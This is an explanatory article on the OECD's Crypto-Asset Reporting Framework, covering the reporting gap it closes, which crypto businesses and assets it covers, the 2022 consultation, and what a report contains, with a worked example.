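# The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework: extending automatic tax reporting to crypto exchanges and other new intermediaries

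## Automatic exchange of tax information and the gap left by crypto-assets

The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) is a set of model tax rules for crypto exchanges and similar businesses. A country that adopts the rules requires these businesses to report their customers' transactions to its tax authority every year, and the authority passes the data to the countries where the customers are resident for tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries that writes many international tax standards, published the rules in October 2022. The first exchanges are due in 2027.

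The OECD modelled CARF on the existing system for reporting bank accounts to tax authorities. It wrote CARF because that system left a gap, which let people move money from reported accounts into crypto-assets that mostly go unreported.

### Third-party reporting

Third-party reporting means that someone other than the taxpayer tells the tax authority about the taxpayer's income or assets. For example, employers report wages and banks report interest. The authority can then compare the tax return with a figure from a party that usually gains nothing by misstating it. Taxpayers know that the authority has this figure, which gives them a reason to declare the income.

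The method needs a third party that can see the income and that the tax authority can legally require to report it. A bank in Singapore can see the interest it pays to a customer who lives in France, but France cannot order the bank to report it to the French authorities. The older remedy was exchange on request, in which one government asks another about a particular person. In an example from The Jerusalem Post's *Your taxes info exchange inner workings*, country B had to ask country A whether a certain Mr. Brown had an account there. Country B would ask only if it already suspected Mr. Brown, so exchange on request misses accounts hidden well enough to avoid suspicion.

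Under automatic exchange, each government collects data from the banks on its territory and sends it abroad every year, without waiting for a request or needing grounds for suspicion. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is the OECD's standard for doing this. The OECD released its main elements in February 2014 and the full text that July, and the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the package in September, according to the preamble of an EU directive on EUR-Lex. The first countries began exchanging data in 2017. The United States has not joined and relies on its own earlier law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, on which the OECD based much of the CRS's design.

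### How the Common Reporting Standard works

In the International Tax Review interview *OECD answers your questions about the global automatic exchange standard*, an OECD official split the standard into two parts: rules under which financial institutions collect and report information, and the exchange of that information between governments. In practice, the data go through four steps.

1. The bank works out which of its customers are resident abroad. A new customer signs a self-certification, which is a statement of identity, tax residence and taxpayer number, and the bank checks it against the identity documents that it collects anyway under anti-money-laundering law. For accounts that predate the rules, the bank searches its files for signs of foreign residence, such as a foreign address. If the customer is a company or trust that mainly holds investments, the bank also has to find out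 who controls it.
2. The bank reports those accounts to the tax authority of its own country. A report gives the customer's name, address, taxpayer number, and date and place of birth, then the account number, the balance, and the interest, dividends or sale proceeds that the account received.
3. That authority sorts the reports by country of residence and sends each country its share, provided that the two countries have an exchange agreement in force.
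4. The home authority compares the data with the tax return. NGM's *Common Reporting Standard*, an accountancy firm's guide, describes this step for Australia, where the tax office uses the incoming data to check whether residents with accounts abroad are complying with Australian tax law.

The bank reports only to the authority where it operates, under local law, and never deals with a foreign government. This avoids the problem of the Singapore bank and the French taxpayer.

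Governments exchanged data on over 171 million accounts in 2024, with a total value of nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The accounts include most bank deposits, investments that an institution holds in custody, and life insurance contracts. By then 116 jurisdictions (countries and territories that run their own tax systems, such as Jersey and Hong Kong) had started exchanging. By comparison, the requests that governments made by the older method in 2024 concerned at least 32,000 taxpayers (OECD, 2025). The €13 trillion is not an estimate of hidden wealth, since many of the account holders presumably declare their accounts.

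Not every participating country runs the system well. The Global Forum, an OECD-hosted body of over 170 members that reviews how countries apply tax-transparency standards, had rated 108 jurisdictions on their practice by late 2025. The OECD reports that 68 were on track, 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. A country can have the right law but do little to check that its banks ask the right questions, and the data later reported and exchanged is then wrong or missing.

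### Crypto-assets and the businesses around them

A blockchain is a record of transactions stored as identical copies on many computers. These computers add new entries by an agreed procedure, so no bank or other central administrator has to maintain the record. Crypto-assets such as bitcoin exist as entries in such records. Anyone can read the entries on the best-known blockchains, but they show addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names.

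A public ledger does not solve the tax authority's problem. An official can see that one address sent two bitcoins to another but may not know who controls either address. Someone has to supply the names, and who can do that depends on how people hold and trade their assets.

A centralised exchange is a company, such as Coinbase or Binance, where customers open accounts, deposit ordinary money or crypto-assets, and trade. The company usually holds its customers' assets for them and records their trades in its own database, so many of these trades never appear on a blockchain. It is the closest thing in the crypto market to a bank, and the most obvious candidate to report to tax authorities.

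Moving an asset on a blockchain requires a private key, a secret number that authorises the transfer. With a self-held wallet, which may be an app or a small device, only the owner has the keys, and no company acts as an intermediary. The OECD distinguishes "hot" wallets, which are online, from "cold" ones, which are offline, but who holds the keys matters more for reporting.

Stablecoins are crypto-assets whose issuers try to keep the price level with an ordinary currency, most often the US dollar, typically by holding reserves in that currency. Someone who sells bitcoin for a dollar stablecoin has something close to dollars without a bank account. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2022) names stablecoins among the assets that the new rules should cover.

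On a decentralised exchange, software on a blockchain runs the trading, and users trade from their own wallets without handing their assets to an operator. On many of these exchanges, a program sets prices by formula and fills trades from a pool of assets that other users have supplied. There may be no company that opens accounts or asks for users' names.

### The two gaps in the CRS

The CRS applies to accounts at financial institutions, so a holding goes unreported if the standard doesn't cover the asset or the business that looks after it. Crypto-assets could go unreported for both reasons. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* (2023) states that in most instances crypto-assets fall outside the standard, which applies to traditional financial assets and ordinary currencies. It adds that even when the standard covers them, people can hold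 them in their own wallets or through exchanges that have no duty to report.

The CRS definitions show how this gap arose. EU law reproduces them in *Council Directive 2011/16/EU* (2011), which the EU amended in 2014 to bring in the CRS. The definition of a "financial asset" lists securities, partnership interests, commodities, swaps, insurance and annuity contracts, and interests in any of these, such as options and futures. It doesn't mention crypto-assets. The list is open-ended, though, because the definition uses the word "includes". A token that represents a share in a company looks like a security, and a lawyer could try to argue that bitcoin is a commodity. This is probably why the OECD wrote that crypto-assets fell outside the CRS "in most instances" rather than always.

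As for the businesses, the directive recognises four kinds of financial institution, and a typical crypto exchange fits none of them comfortably:

- A custodial institution holds financial assets for others, and earns at least 20% of its gross income from doing so and from related services. An exchange may hold billions in bitcoin for its customers, but if bitcoin is not a financial asset, none of the income from holding it counts towards the 20%.
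- A depository institution accepts deposits in the ordinary course of a banking or similar business. An exchange that keeps customers' dollars or euros between trades does something like this, and whether it is similar enough to banking is open to dispute.
- An investment entity mainly trades for customers in instruments such as securities, foreign exchange and commodity futures, or manages financial assets or money for them. "Mainly" means at least half of its gross income. Trading in crypto-assets is not on the list, but an exchange that looks after a lot of ordinary money for its customers might come close. (The directive also counts certain funds that another financial institution manages.)
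- A specified insurance company sells insurance or annuity contracts that build up a cash value, which has nothing to do with running an exchange.

The gap in the institutions covered results largely from the gap in the assets covered. Because crypto-assets were not financial assets, a business that dealt in little else had trouble qualifying as a financial institution. Some exchanges may still have been covered by the CRS, since the OECD says only that exchanges have no reporting duty "if they are not Financial Institutions". Given the definitions, most probably were not, but this is an inference from the rules and is not based on a count of exchanges.

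Suppose that Claire, who lives in France, has €200,000 in a savings account in Singapore. Each year her bank reports the balance and interest to the Singapore tax authority, which sends the data to France. She then transfers all the money to a crypto exchange in a third country and buys bitcoin. The bank's last report shows that the account has closed but not where the money went, because the CRS covers balances and income, not the destination of payments. The exchange is not a financial institution under its own country's law, so it reports nothing. Two years later Claire sells the bitcoin at a profit of €80,000. The gain is taxable in France, but, as before 2014, the French authority will learn of it only if she declares it or if an official becomes suspicious enough to send a request abroad.

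Nothing Claire did before her tax return came due was illegal or even difficult. This worried the OECD, and not only because of people who already owned crypto-assets. It warned that recent gains in tax transparency would be "gradually eroded", meaning that people could move some of the money the CRS had only just made visible into crypto-assets, where it would no longer be reported. The OECD based this warning on how the market works and gave no figure for the money that had moved. This is a good argument for closing the gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

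Claire could also withdraw the bitcoin to a wallet she controls herself. Redefining "financial institution" would not cover this case, because no institution would hold the bitcoin. An exchange can report the transfer to an outside wallet, but it cannot see what the owner does with the assets afterwards.

### From the G20's mandate to an OECD standard

According to the OECD, the G20 asked it in April 2021 to develop a framework for automatically exchanging tax information on crypto-assets. The OECD opened a public consultation on a draft on 22 March 2022, with comments due by 29 April, according to PwC's *OECD release public consultation document concerning Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2022). The OECD's Committee on Fiscal Affairs approved the rules on 26 August 2022, and the OECD published them on 10 October.

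The committee approved changes to the CRS at the same time. According to the OECD's *Consolidated Text of the Common Reporting Standard 2025* (2025), these extended the standard to digital currencies issued by central banks and to some kinds of electronic money, as well as to funds and derivatives that let people invest in crypto-assets without owning them directly. The OECD's revised definition of a financial asset now includes an option or futures contract on a crypto-asset, but still not the crypto-asset itself. If Claire buys a fund that invests in bitcoin, her holding falls under the CRS, but if she buys bitcoin on an exchange, the transaction falls under CARF.

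The 2022 text set out what exchanges had to collect and report, with a commentary, but the OECD was still working on the agreements for governments to exchange the data, the computer format for sending it, and detailed enforcement requirements. The 2023 publication added a multilateral agreement for tax authorities to sign and a fuller section on enforcement. The OECD left the computer format for separate release.

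On 8 June 2023 the OECD Council, in which member governments sit, revised its 2014 recommendation on automatic exchange of tax information to cover CARF as well as the CRS. OECD recommendations carry political weight but are not legally binding. A crypto exchange has to report under CARF only once a country with authority over it has put the rules into its own law.

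## Who must report, and why the OECD wrote separate rules

A country that adopts CARF has to tell businesses which of them must report. The OECD calls these businesses "Reporting Crypto-Asset Service Providers", or reporting providers for short, and defines one as a person or entity whose business "provides a service effectuating Exchange Transactions for or on behalf of customers". A reporting provider can do this as the customer's counterparty, as an intermediary, or "by making available a trading platform".

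### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition covers only those who provide the service "as a business". This leaves out people who do so very rarely and for non-commercial reasons, such as a student who once swaps a friend's bitcoin for euros. Countries can use their own rules on what counts as a business. The definition sets no minimum size, so someone who makes a living selling bitcoin from home is a reporting provider, as Coinbase is.

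An "Exchange Transaction" is a trade of a relevant crypto-asset for ordinary currency or for another relevant crypto-asset. Nearly any crypto-asset that people can use for payment or investment is relevant. The OECD defines "effectuating" broadly, to include any service through which a customer can make such a trade. An investment fund that holds bitcoin is not covered, because its investors cannot trade crypto through it. A transfer moves crypto between accounts or addresses without a trade that the firm knows of. A reporting provider must report the transfers it makes for its customers, but a firm that makes only transfers is not a reporting provider.

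The phrase "for or on behalf of customers" excludes validators, the people and companies whose computers check new entries on a blockchain. No trade on the blockchain would go through without them, and they usually earn fees for the work. But the traders are not their customers, and validators would have no names to report.

The three ways of providing the service differ in the role the business plays in the trade. A counterparty trades directly with the customer, for example by selling them its own bitcoin. An intermediary carries out the customer's trade with someone else. The operator of a trading platform provides the software on which customers trade with each other, and qualifies only if it has control or sufficient influence over the platform. In its commentary on the rules, the OECD says a business can also qualify in other ways if in practice it provides an exchange service, whatever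 technology it uses.

The OECD defined reporting providers by what a business does rather than by what licence it holds. It chose businesses that carry out exchanges because they have the best view of the trades and of what the assets are worth, and because anti-money-laundering standards already require them to identify their customers. It didn't explain why it made no use of licences, but the reason is probably that crypto businesses had only recently come under financial regulation, and in many countries they still needed no licence in 2022. A licence test would have produced no reporting providers in those countries, and elsewhere it would have favoured exchanges that operated without a licence. The drawback of a functional test is that it is less certain than a licence test, since a firm may need a lawyer to tell it whether it "effectuates" exchanges.

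### Applying the definition

A centralised exchange is the easiest case to classify. It qualifies if customers trade with each other on its platform, or if it trades with them itself and earns the gap between its buying and selling prices. It doesn't have to hold their assets. Cayman Finance's *How will the OECD’s Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework impact your business?*, a guide from a financial industry body, counts exchange apps "with or without offering custodial services".

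A broker qualifies because it completes its clients' orders to buy and sell. If it places those orders on someone else's exchange, the exchange must treat the broker as its customer. Both may then report the same trade, the broker under the client's name and the exchange under the broker's.

The OECD's rules cover dealers that trade on their own account if they buy from and sell to customers, since the dealer is the counterparty. A person who trades only to invest their own money has no customers and is not covered. The operator of a crypto ATM, a machine that sells crypto for cash or buys it back, is also a reporting provider, even though the customer may use the machine once and never open an account.

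A company becomes a reporting provider by buying newly issued crypto-assets from the issuer and reselling them to customers, but not by issuing them.

A price bulletin board, where people post the prices at which they would buy or sell, is outside the definition because nobody can complete a trade on it. HMRC's *Making available a trading platform*, guidance from the UK tax authority, contrasts this with software that its owner markets as "decentralised" but that automatically matches buyers with sellers. A company that keeps control over how that software works and profits from it is a reporting provider.

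Someone who only creates or sells wallet software is also outside the definition, as long as they don't use it to provide an exchange service. Many wallet apps have a button for swapping one crypto-asset for another, and a developer who runs the swap service behind that button may be covered even if they never hold users' assets. RegFollower reports that the OECD's first published answers to questions about CARF confirm that services without custody can meet the definition.

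By contrast, a wallet company that offers only custody is not a reporting provider under the definition, because it holds customers' crypto and sends it where they ask but carries out no exchanges. This is odd, since such a company can see its customers' balances and often knows their names. Suppose Claire, the French resident from the earlier example, buys bitcoin on an exchange and moves it to a custody company. The exchange has to report the purchase and the transfer, while the custody company reports nothing about the bitcoin it now holds. If the company later starts exchanging crypto for its customers, it becomes a reporting provider and has to report their transfers as well as their trades.

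A payment processor, which lets shops accept crypto, qualifies as a reporting provider if it takes bitcoin from the buyer and delivers euros to the shop, because it has exchanged crypto for ordinary currency. If it passes on the bitcoin itself, it has only made a transfer, which is not enough on its own to qualify. A qualifying processor has an extra duty when it transfers crypto to pay for goods or services worth more than $50,000. Its customer is normally the shop, but for such a purchase it must also treat the buyer as a customer if anti-money-laundering law already requires it to check the buyer's identity for that payment. The OECD included this rule because someone who buys a car with bitcoin disposes of the bitcoin, and may make a taxable gain without selling it for money.

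### Overlap with anti-money-laundering rules and the CRS

The new class is modelled on one in anti-money-laundering policy. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, uses the term "virtual asset service provider" (VASP) for crypto businesses that must identify their customers. A business is a VASP if it carries out any of five activities for others, which Global Digital Finance (2022), a crypto industry body, listed in its response to the OECD's consultation. The table compares these activities with the tests for a reporting provider and for a financial institution under the OECD's amended CRS.

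| Activity that makes a firm a VASP | Does it make the firm a reporting provider? | Does it make the firm a CRS financial institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging crypto-assets for ordinary currency | Yes | Not for assets such as bitcoin |
| Exchanging one crypto-asset for another | Yes | Not for assets such as bitcoin |
| Transferring crypto-assets | No | No |
| Holding or administering crypto-assets, or the keys to them | No | Sometimes, depending on the assets and on whether the firm can move them |
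| Providing financial services for an issuer's sale of a crypto-asset | Only if it carries out exchanges, for example by buying the assets and reselling them to customers | Only if it meets one of the CRS tests, for example by trading mainly in securities for customers |

Reporting providers are therefore roughly those VASPs that carry out trades. A firm that only holds or transfers crypto is a VASP but not a reporting provider, so the OECD's category is narrower for those activities. Global Digital Finance argued that the FATF's category was narrower and more clearly defined. It had a point about clarity, because the FATF uses a closed list and the OECD an open-ended one.

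The overlap saves work where countries apply the FATF's standards, because the exchange already has identity documents for its customers and can check a self-certification against them. The industry body pointed out that many countries did not yet apply the standards in 2022. The OECD's rules partly deal with this. For example, when a customer is a company, a provider may have to find out who controls it. If local law doesn't require checks that meet the FATF's standards, the provider must still carry out substantially similar ones.

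Two of the CRS classes depend on the shares of income described earlier, 20% for a custodial institution and half for an investment entity. CARF has no such threshold, so a bank that earns 1% of its income from selling bitcoin to its customers is a reporting provider for those sales. It remains a financial institution for its deposits.

A crypto exchange can also belong to both classes. If it holds electronic money for customers, the amended CRS treats it as a depository institution. If it holds shares issued as crypto-assets, it may be a custodial institution. Under the OECD's commentary on the amended CRS, fees for holding, transferring and exchanging crypto in custody now count towards the 20%, so an exchange that does little business in such shares could qualify mainly because of its bitcoin fees. A company that stores customers' keys but cannot use them to move the assets is not a custodial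 institution.

### Accounts and transactions

The OECD could have tried to close the gap by adding crypto-assets to the CRS's list of financial assets and exchanges to its list of institutions. Instead, it wrote a separate framework, explaining only briefly that it did so because of the "specific features of the Crypto-Asset markets". The features it described were the new intermediaries and how easily people can hold and move crypto without any intermediary.

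Reporting under the CRS is based on accounts. This works well when money stays in them, because the tax authority can see from the yearly balance that there is something to ask about. But owners can move crypto out of the system of intermediaries altogether. Suppose Claire buys €200,000 of bitcoin on an exchange in January and withdraws it to a self-held wallet in November. A CRS-style report would show a zero balance on 31 December, with no interest or sale proceeds. Under CARF, the exchange reports both the €200,000 purchase and the transfer, so the French tax authority at least knows that she bought the bitcoin.

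Some crypto businesses have no account balance to report, but they can still report trades. A crypto ATM operator may deal with a customer for only two minutes, and an exchange without custody never holds its customers' assets.

Transactions are also closer to what most countries tax. The OECD chose reportable events that are likely to lead to taxes on income or capital gains. Someone who swaps bitcoin for another crypto-asset may owe tax on the gain even though no ordinary money has changed hands. CARF treats the swap as a disposal of the first asset and an acquisition of the second.

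A drawback of this choice is that exchanges do not have to report balances under CARF. If Claire bought her bitcoin before the rules took effect and then leaves it untouched on the exchange, the exchange has no transactions to report. This matters little before she sells if her country taxes only gains, but a country that taxes wealth would have more use for her balance.

Businesses had their own reasons to prefer rules closer to the CRS. Global Digital Finance wanted the OECD to start with a similar regime for crypto and reconsider once the industry had matured. Business at OECD (2022), which represents business in the OECD's work, argued that it was "significantly easier" to report which customers held crypto than to report everything in the draft. That is probably true, since a year-end balance is one figure per asset, whereas a year of trading can involve thousands of transactions. Global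 Digital Finance added that many crypto-assets trade only against other crypto-assets, so an exchange may have no market price in dollars or euros, and different exchanges might value the same trade differently. The OECD reduced the volume of reporting by asking for yearly totals per type of asset, but an exchange still has to value each crypto-to-crypto trade in ordinary currency at the time it happens.

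### Changes to the CRS and the avoidance of double reporting

The OECD left some new products to the CRS because they behave like bank accounts or investment funds. One is electronic money, a digital claim on its issuer for a fixed amount of one ordinary currency. A product qualifies only if the issuer receives the customer's money in advance and its regulator requires it to redeem the claim at face value whenever the customer asks. Some stablecoins meet this definition. A company that holds such products for customers counts as a depository institution and reports each customer's total balance, as a bank would for a deposit. The OECD exempted low-value holdings, as well as products that exist only to send money from one person to another, for example from a migrant worker to relatives.

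Central bank digital currency, which is ordinary currency that a central bank issues in digital form, gets similar treatment. Central banks do not normally report under the CRS, but the OECD requires them to report digital currency accounts they run directly for the public. Without this rule, people could avoid CRS reporting by moving money from a commercial bank to the central bank.

The amendments extend reporting to crypto funds as well as crypto derivatives. A professionally managed fund that earns most of its income by investing in bitcoin is now an investment entity. Its owners have a stake in the fund rather than bitcoin they can withdraw, so account-based reporting suits these funds.

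Two frameworks for similar assets could easily produce duplicate reports. The OECD dealt with this mainly by dividing the assets between them. Electronic money that meets the definition and central bank digital currency fall under the CRS alone, while trades in bitcoin itself fall under CARF. The OECD also separated the businesses. When it extended the investment entity class to firms that manage crypto for others, it specified that carrying out exchanges for customers does not count as managing. Otherwise, many exchanges might have become financial institutions simply for handling customers' trades.

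Some assets still fall under both frameworks. A share that a company issues as a token on a blockchain is a financial asset under the CRS and a relevant crypto-asset under CARF. The OECD lets countries drop part of the CRS report for such assets. In its example, a customer starts the year with five tokenised shares at a crypto exchange that is also a financial institution, then buys three and sells two. The exchange reports the value of the account under the CRS and the purchases and sales under CARF, but does not have to report the sale proceeds again under the CRS. In a country that has not adopted this option, an exchange may have to report the proceeds twice. A business under both frameworks can use the same checks on new customers for both.

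Two providers can both report the same trade under these rules, as the broker and the exchange might. The OECD asked about this in its March 2022 draft. Global Digital Finance replied that duplicates were highly likely, but that requiring providers to look for them would be too burdensome and might cause some trades to go unreported. It suggested that tax authorities might have to accept duplicates.

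### The 2022 consultation

Respondents had just over five weeks to comment on the draft. ICAEW, an accountancy body for England and Wales, objected that more time would have produced more detailed answers. The OECD released the comments in May and scheduled a public meeting for the 23rd, according to KPMG's *OECD: Comments on tax transparency framework for crypto-assets* (2022).

Global Digital Finance, whose patron members included the exchanges Coinbase, BitMEX and Huobi, supported the aim of tax transparency but thought the draft went much too far beyond the CRS. Business at OECD supported better compliance but had "serious reservations" about whether governments would gain enough from the extra data to justify the cost. Both had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but several of their points were about workability, and the final text moved closer to their position on some of these.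 Other respondents may have asked for the same things, so it is hard to attribute any change to one letter.

The definition of who must report changed least between the draft and the final text. Global Digital Finance, an industry body, wanted the OECD to replace the word "effectuating" with the FATF's list of activities. Failing that, it wanted platform operators to report only if they would have had the necessary information even without CARF. The OECD kept the word and an open-ended clause in the commentary that the group had found unclear, but it narrowed the test for who makes a platform available. Under the draft, anyone with "sufficient knowledge" of the trades could count, even without control over the platform. The draft's examples were websites that give access to a platform and aggregators, which look for prices across several platforms. The final text requires control or sufficient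 influence, which countries are to judge in line with FATF guidance.

The OECD's draft excluded little more than central bank digital currency and tokens that work like shop vouchers. The industry body complained that the rules would cover digital tokens for artworks, domain names and game items when nobody has to report the sale of an ordinary painting. It proposed excluding any token that represents something the CRS would not cover. As a fallback, it suggested the FATF's test of whether people can use the token for payment or investment. The final rules follow the fallback and exclude a token if the provider has adequately determined that it cannot serve either purpose. If in doubt, the provider has to report.

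The largest concession was on privacy. Under the draft, tax authorities could choose to receive a list of the outside wallet addresses to which each customer had sent crypto. Because anyone can read the best-known blockchains, an official who knows who owns an address can often follow every payment into and out of it. Global Digital Finance argued that this went far beyond disclosing a bank account number, that one customer might have thousands of addresses, and that a hacker who stole the list could use it too. It proposed that governments exchange addresses only on request. Under the final text, the provider reports only the total amount and value that a customer sent to wallets not known to belong to a VASP or a financial institution. If the total looks suspicious, the tax authority can ask for the addresses through the older method of exchange on request.

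The OECD also removed a requirement that customers confirm their self-certification every 36 months. Providers now need a new one, or a reasonable explanation, only when something suggests that the old one is wrong. The draft had left the threshold for retail payments blank. Global Digital Finance gave £10,000 as an example of a threshold high enough to filter out ordinary shopping, and the OECD set it at $50,000.

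The framework does not exempt small firms. Global Digital Finance had asked for reduced reporting by companies less than five years old or with gross income under £5 million, and Business at OECD had asked for a "sandbox" that would free new entrants from reporting for three to four years. They argued that fixed compliance costs burden new firms most and so protect the large exchanges from competition. This concern is fair, and the rules probably do have this effect. But because crypto is easy to move, an exemption for new exchanges would have let customers avoid reporting by switching to a younger exchange every few years.

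Business at OECD also wanted at least two to three years of preparation, based on its members' experience with the CRS and the earlier American law. The first exchanges of data will cover trades made in 2026, so the first providers to report had a little over three years between the publication of the rules and the start of that year.

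## What a report contains and how users are identified

Under CARF, a reporting provider adds up each customer's transactions for the year and finds out where the customer is resident for tax. The customer's residence determines which country the provider's tax authority should send the totals to.

### Which assets count

The OECD defines a crypto-asset as any "digital representation of value" that relies on cryptography and a distributed ledger such as a blockchain, or on similar technology, to secure its transactions. The word "value" excludes uses of the technology that give nobody anything to trade. For example, a shipping company that logs its containers on a blockchain has not created a crypto-asset, because the log gives no one a right to the goods. The rules do cover trades that a centralised exchange records only in its own database, because a trade doesn't have to appear on the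 distributed ledger.

The definition of a crypto-asset is meant to cover assets that people can hold and transfer without a bank or broker. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025), a set of answers to questions from businesses and governments, applies this to shares and bonds. If people can legally hold and transfer a tokenised share only through accounts at banks or custodians, it is not a crypto-asset, even though it is on a blockchain.

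A relevant crypto-asset is one whose transactions a provider has to report. Every crypto-asset is relevant unless it belongs to one of three excluded groups:

- central bank digital currency;
- electronic money that meets the OECD's conditions;
- assets that people cannot use for payment or investment, if the provider has "adequately determined" this.

Central bank digital currency and electronic money fall under the CRS instead, and assets that can't be used for payment or investment don't have to be reported at all. To decide whether an asset is covered, a provider can start from the classification it already made under anti-money-laundering law. If the asset is a virtual asset under the FATF's standards because people can pay or invest with it, it is also a relevant crypto-asset.

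Bitcoin is clearly a relevant crypto-asset. It has value and runs on a blockchain. No central bank issues it, it gives its owner no claim on an issuer, and people use it both to pay and to invest.

A dollar stablecoin counts as excluded electronic money, rather than a relevant crypto-asset, if it meets the conditions described earlier, including the right to redeem it at face value, and if people other than the issuer accept it as payment. According to the OECD's 2025 answers, the right to redeem must cover every token in the issue, and substantive limits on redemption disqualify the product, though a reasonable fee or an identity check does not. A stablecoin that only large trading firms could redeem would therefore presumably be a relevant crypto-asset. The provider may rely on regulators' approvals of the product instead of investigating the issuer itself.

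A stablecoin's status also affects how an exchange reports bitcoin trades made with it. If Claire, the French resident from the earlier examples, buys bitcoin with a stablecoin that counts as electronic money, the exchange reports the trade as a purchase with ordinary currency. If the stablecoin is a relevant crypto-asset, the same trade is a swap, and the exchange reports both the stablecoin she gave up and the bitcoin she received.

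A collectible token, often called a non-fungible token or NFT, is a unique entry on a blockchain that may represent a digital picture or a work of art. The OECD's 2023 commentary says that NFTs traded on a marketplace are relevant crypto-assets, even if the seller calls them collectibles. Most people buy NFTs on marketplaces, so few NFTs could be excluded from reporting. The OECD's 2025 answers allow a provider to exclude more of them. The NFT must represent neither a financial asset nor an interchangeable crypto-asset such as bitcoin, nobody may market it as an investment, and it must fall outside both financial regulation and the FATF's definition of a virtual asset. It must also have a low value, for example because it has never traded above $200, and no meaningful trading volume. A €40 picture that has been traded twice is probably excluded, while one that sold for €5,000 is not. Countries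 may set their own figures, so the same token could be reportable in one country but not in another.

Game credits that exist only in a company's ordinary database are not crypto-assets. If the company puts them on a blockchain, they are normally still excluded as long as players can spend them only on specified goods and services within a closed network. Players must also be unable to trade them outside that network or sell them at a market price anywhere, including to each other inside the game.

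### The reportable totals

A report begins with the customer's name, address, country or countries of tax residence, taxpayer number and date of birth. It also identifies the provider, so that the authorities can trace a mistake to its source. The provider then gives yearly totals for each relevant crypto-asset in which the customer had transactions. The table lists the totals that the OECD requires.

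| Reported total | What the provider includes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with ordinary currency | Crypto that the customer bought with euros, dollars and so on | Amount paid |
| Sales for ordinary currency | Crypto that the customer sold for such currency | Amount received |
| Acquisitions for other crypto | The asset that the customer received in a swap | Market value |
| Disposals for other crypto | The asset that the customer gave up in a swap | Market value |
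| Large retail payments | Payments above $50,000 for goods or services | Market value |
| Other transfers to the customer | Deposits, rewards, free tokens and similar receipts | Market value |
| Other transfers by the customer | Withdrawals, smaller payments and similar transfers | Market value |
| Transfers to unidentified wallets | Transfers to addresses that the provider does not know to belong to a VASP or a financial institution | Market value |

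Along with each value, the provider gives the number of units. It also gives the number of transactions, except for transfers to unidentified wallets.

How a large retail payment is reported depends on whom the provider is acting for. Suppose someone pays a car dealer $60,000 in bitcoin through a payment firm. If the firm acts for the buyer, it reports a large retail payment. If it acts for the dealer, it reports a transfer to the dealer, plus a retail payment under the buyer's name if anti-money-laundering law requires the identity check mentioned earlier. The buyer might try to avoid being reported by making two payments of $30,000. The OECD expects countries to look out for such splitting and to ensure that providers report the pieces as a large retail payment.

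Providers also have to classify the remaining transfers if they know the purpose. According to *Crypto Asset Reporting Framework*, a guide by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, the options in the reporting file include airdrops (free distributions of tokens), staking income (rewards for locking up crypto-assets to help validate a blockchain's entries), mining income, loans, collateral, and transfers to or from another reporting provider. Providers can also choose "other" or "unknown". The classification is useful because a tax authority may want to tax a staking reward but not a deposit from the customer's own wallet.

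Under the OECD's wording, a withdrawal to a self-held wallet belongs in both the total for unidentified wallets and the total for other transfers by the customer, so an official who added the two would count it twice. The total for unidentified wallets also depends on what the provider knows. If Claire sends bitcoin to her account at another exchange, and the first exchange doesn't recognise the address, the transfer counts as one to an unidentified wallet. The total can therefore exceed the amount that customers moved to their own wallets. The provider has to keep the addresses for at least five years in case a tax authority asks for them.

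### Aggregation and valuation

The provider adds up transactions separately for each type of asset. Bitcoins are interchangeable, so a year of bitcoin purchases with ordinary currency becomes a single total. Each NFT is normally its own type, since two NFTs may have quite different values. To prevent confusion over names, the OECD wants providers to identify an asset by its code in an international register of digital tokens, if it has one, and otherwise by its full name.

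The provider has to value each transaction at the time it happens. If a customer swaps one unit of an asset when it is worth €3,000 and another when it is worth €2,000, the total is €5,000, whatever the price at the end of the year. When the customer pays or receives ordinary currency, the provider can use that amount. If the transactions involve several currencies, the provider converts the amounts into one currency at the time of each transaction.

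Swaps between crypto-assets are harder to value because no euros or dollars change hands. The exchange can usually use the prices at which it trades each asset for ordinary currency. If one side of the swap is a new token with no such price, the exchange gives it the same value as the asset on the other side.

In a transfer, there may be no payment or other asset given in exchange that could be used to value the crypto-asset. If the provider doesn't trade the asset for ordinary currency, the OECD tells it to use the value in its own accounts. If it has no such value, it should use one from a reliable company or website that collects crypto prices, then its own most recent valuation, and only then a reasonable estimate. The provider has to indicate in the file which method it used, so the tax authority can see when a figure may be rough.

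Providers report all these values net of transaction fees. A taxpayer's own figures may therefore differ slightly from the report without being wrong, for instance if their country of residence lets buyers include fees in an asset's cost for tax purposes.

### A worked report

Suppose that Marta opens an account at an exchange outside her home country, which taxes gains on swaps. Ignoring fees, she does the following in her first year:

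1. She buys 2 bitcoin (BTC) for €100,000.
2. She swaps 1 BTC, now worth €60,000, for 20 ether (ETH), the main asset of the Ethereum blockchain.
3. She receives 0.1 ETH, worth €300, as a staking reward.
4. She sends 10 ETH, worth €30,000, to a self-held wallet.

The exchange reports these transactions as follows.

| Reported total | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with ordinary currency | €100,000; 2 BTC; 1 transaction | None |
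| Sales for ordinary currency | None | None |
| Acquisitions for other crypto | None | €60,000; 20 ETH; 1 transaction |
| Disposals for other crypto | €60,000; 1 BTC; 1 transaction | None |
| Large retail payments | None | None |
| Other transfers to the customer | None | €300; 0.1 ETH; 1 transaction, marked as staking income |
| Other transfers by the customer | None | €30,000; 10 ETH; 1 transaction, marked "other" or "unknown" |
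| Transfers to unidentified wallets | None | €30,000; 10 ETH |

Marta's tax authority can use these figures to calculate her gain. She paid €50,000 for each bitcoin and disposed of one for €60,000, so she gained €10,000, assuming she had no other bitcoin. The figures also show €300 of staking income. If she declared neither on her tax return, an official has good grounds to write to her.

The calculation works because Marta made only one purchase. If she had bought one bitcoin for €40,000 in February and the other for €60,000 in September, before the October swap, the report would look the same except that it would show two purchases. Her gain would be €20,000 if her country treats the coins she bought first as the ones she swapped, or €10,000 if it uses the average cost. The totals don't include dates or individual prices, so in a country that counts the oldest coins first, the authority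 would need Marta's own records to check her gain.

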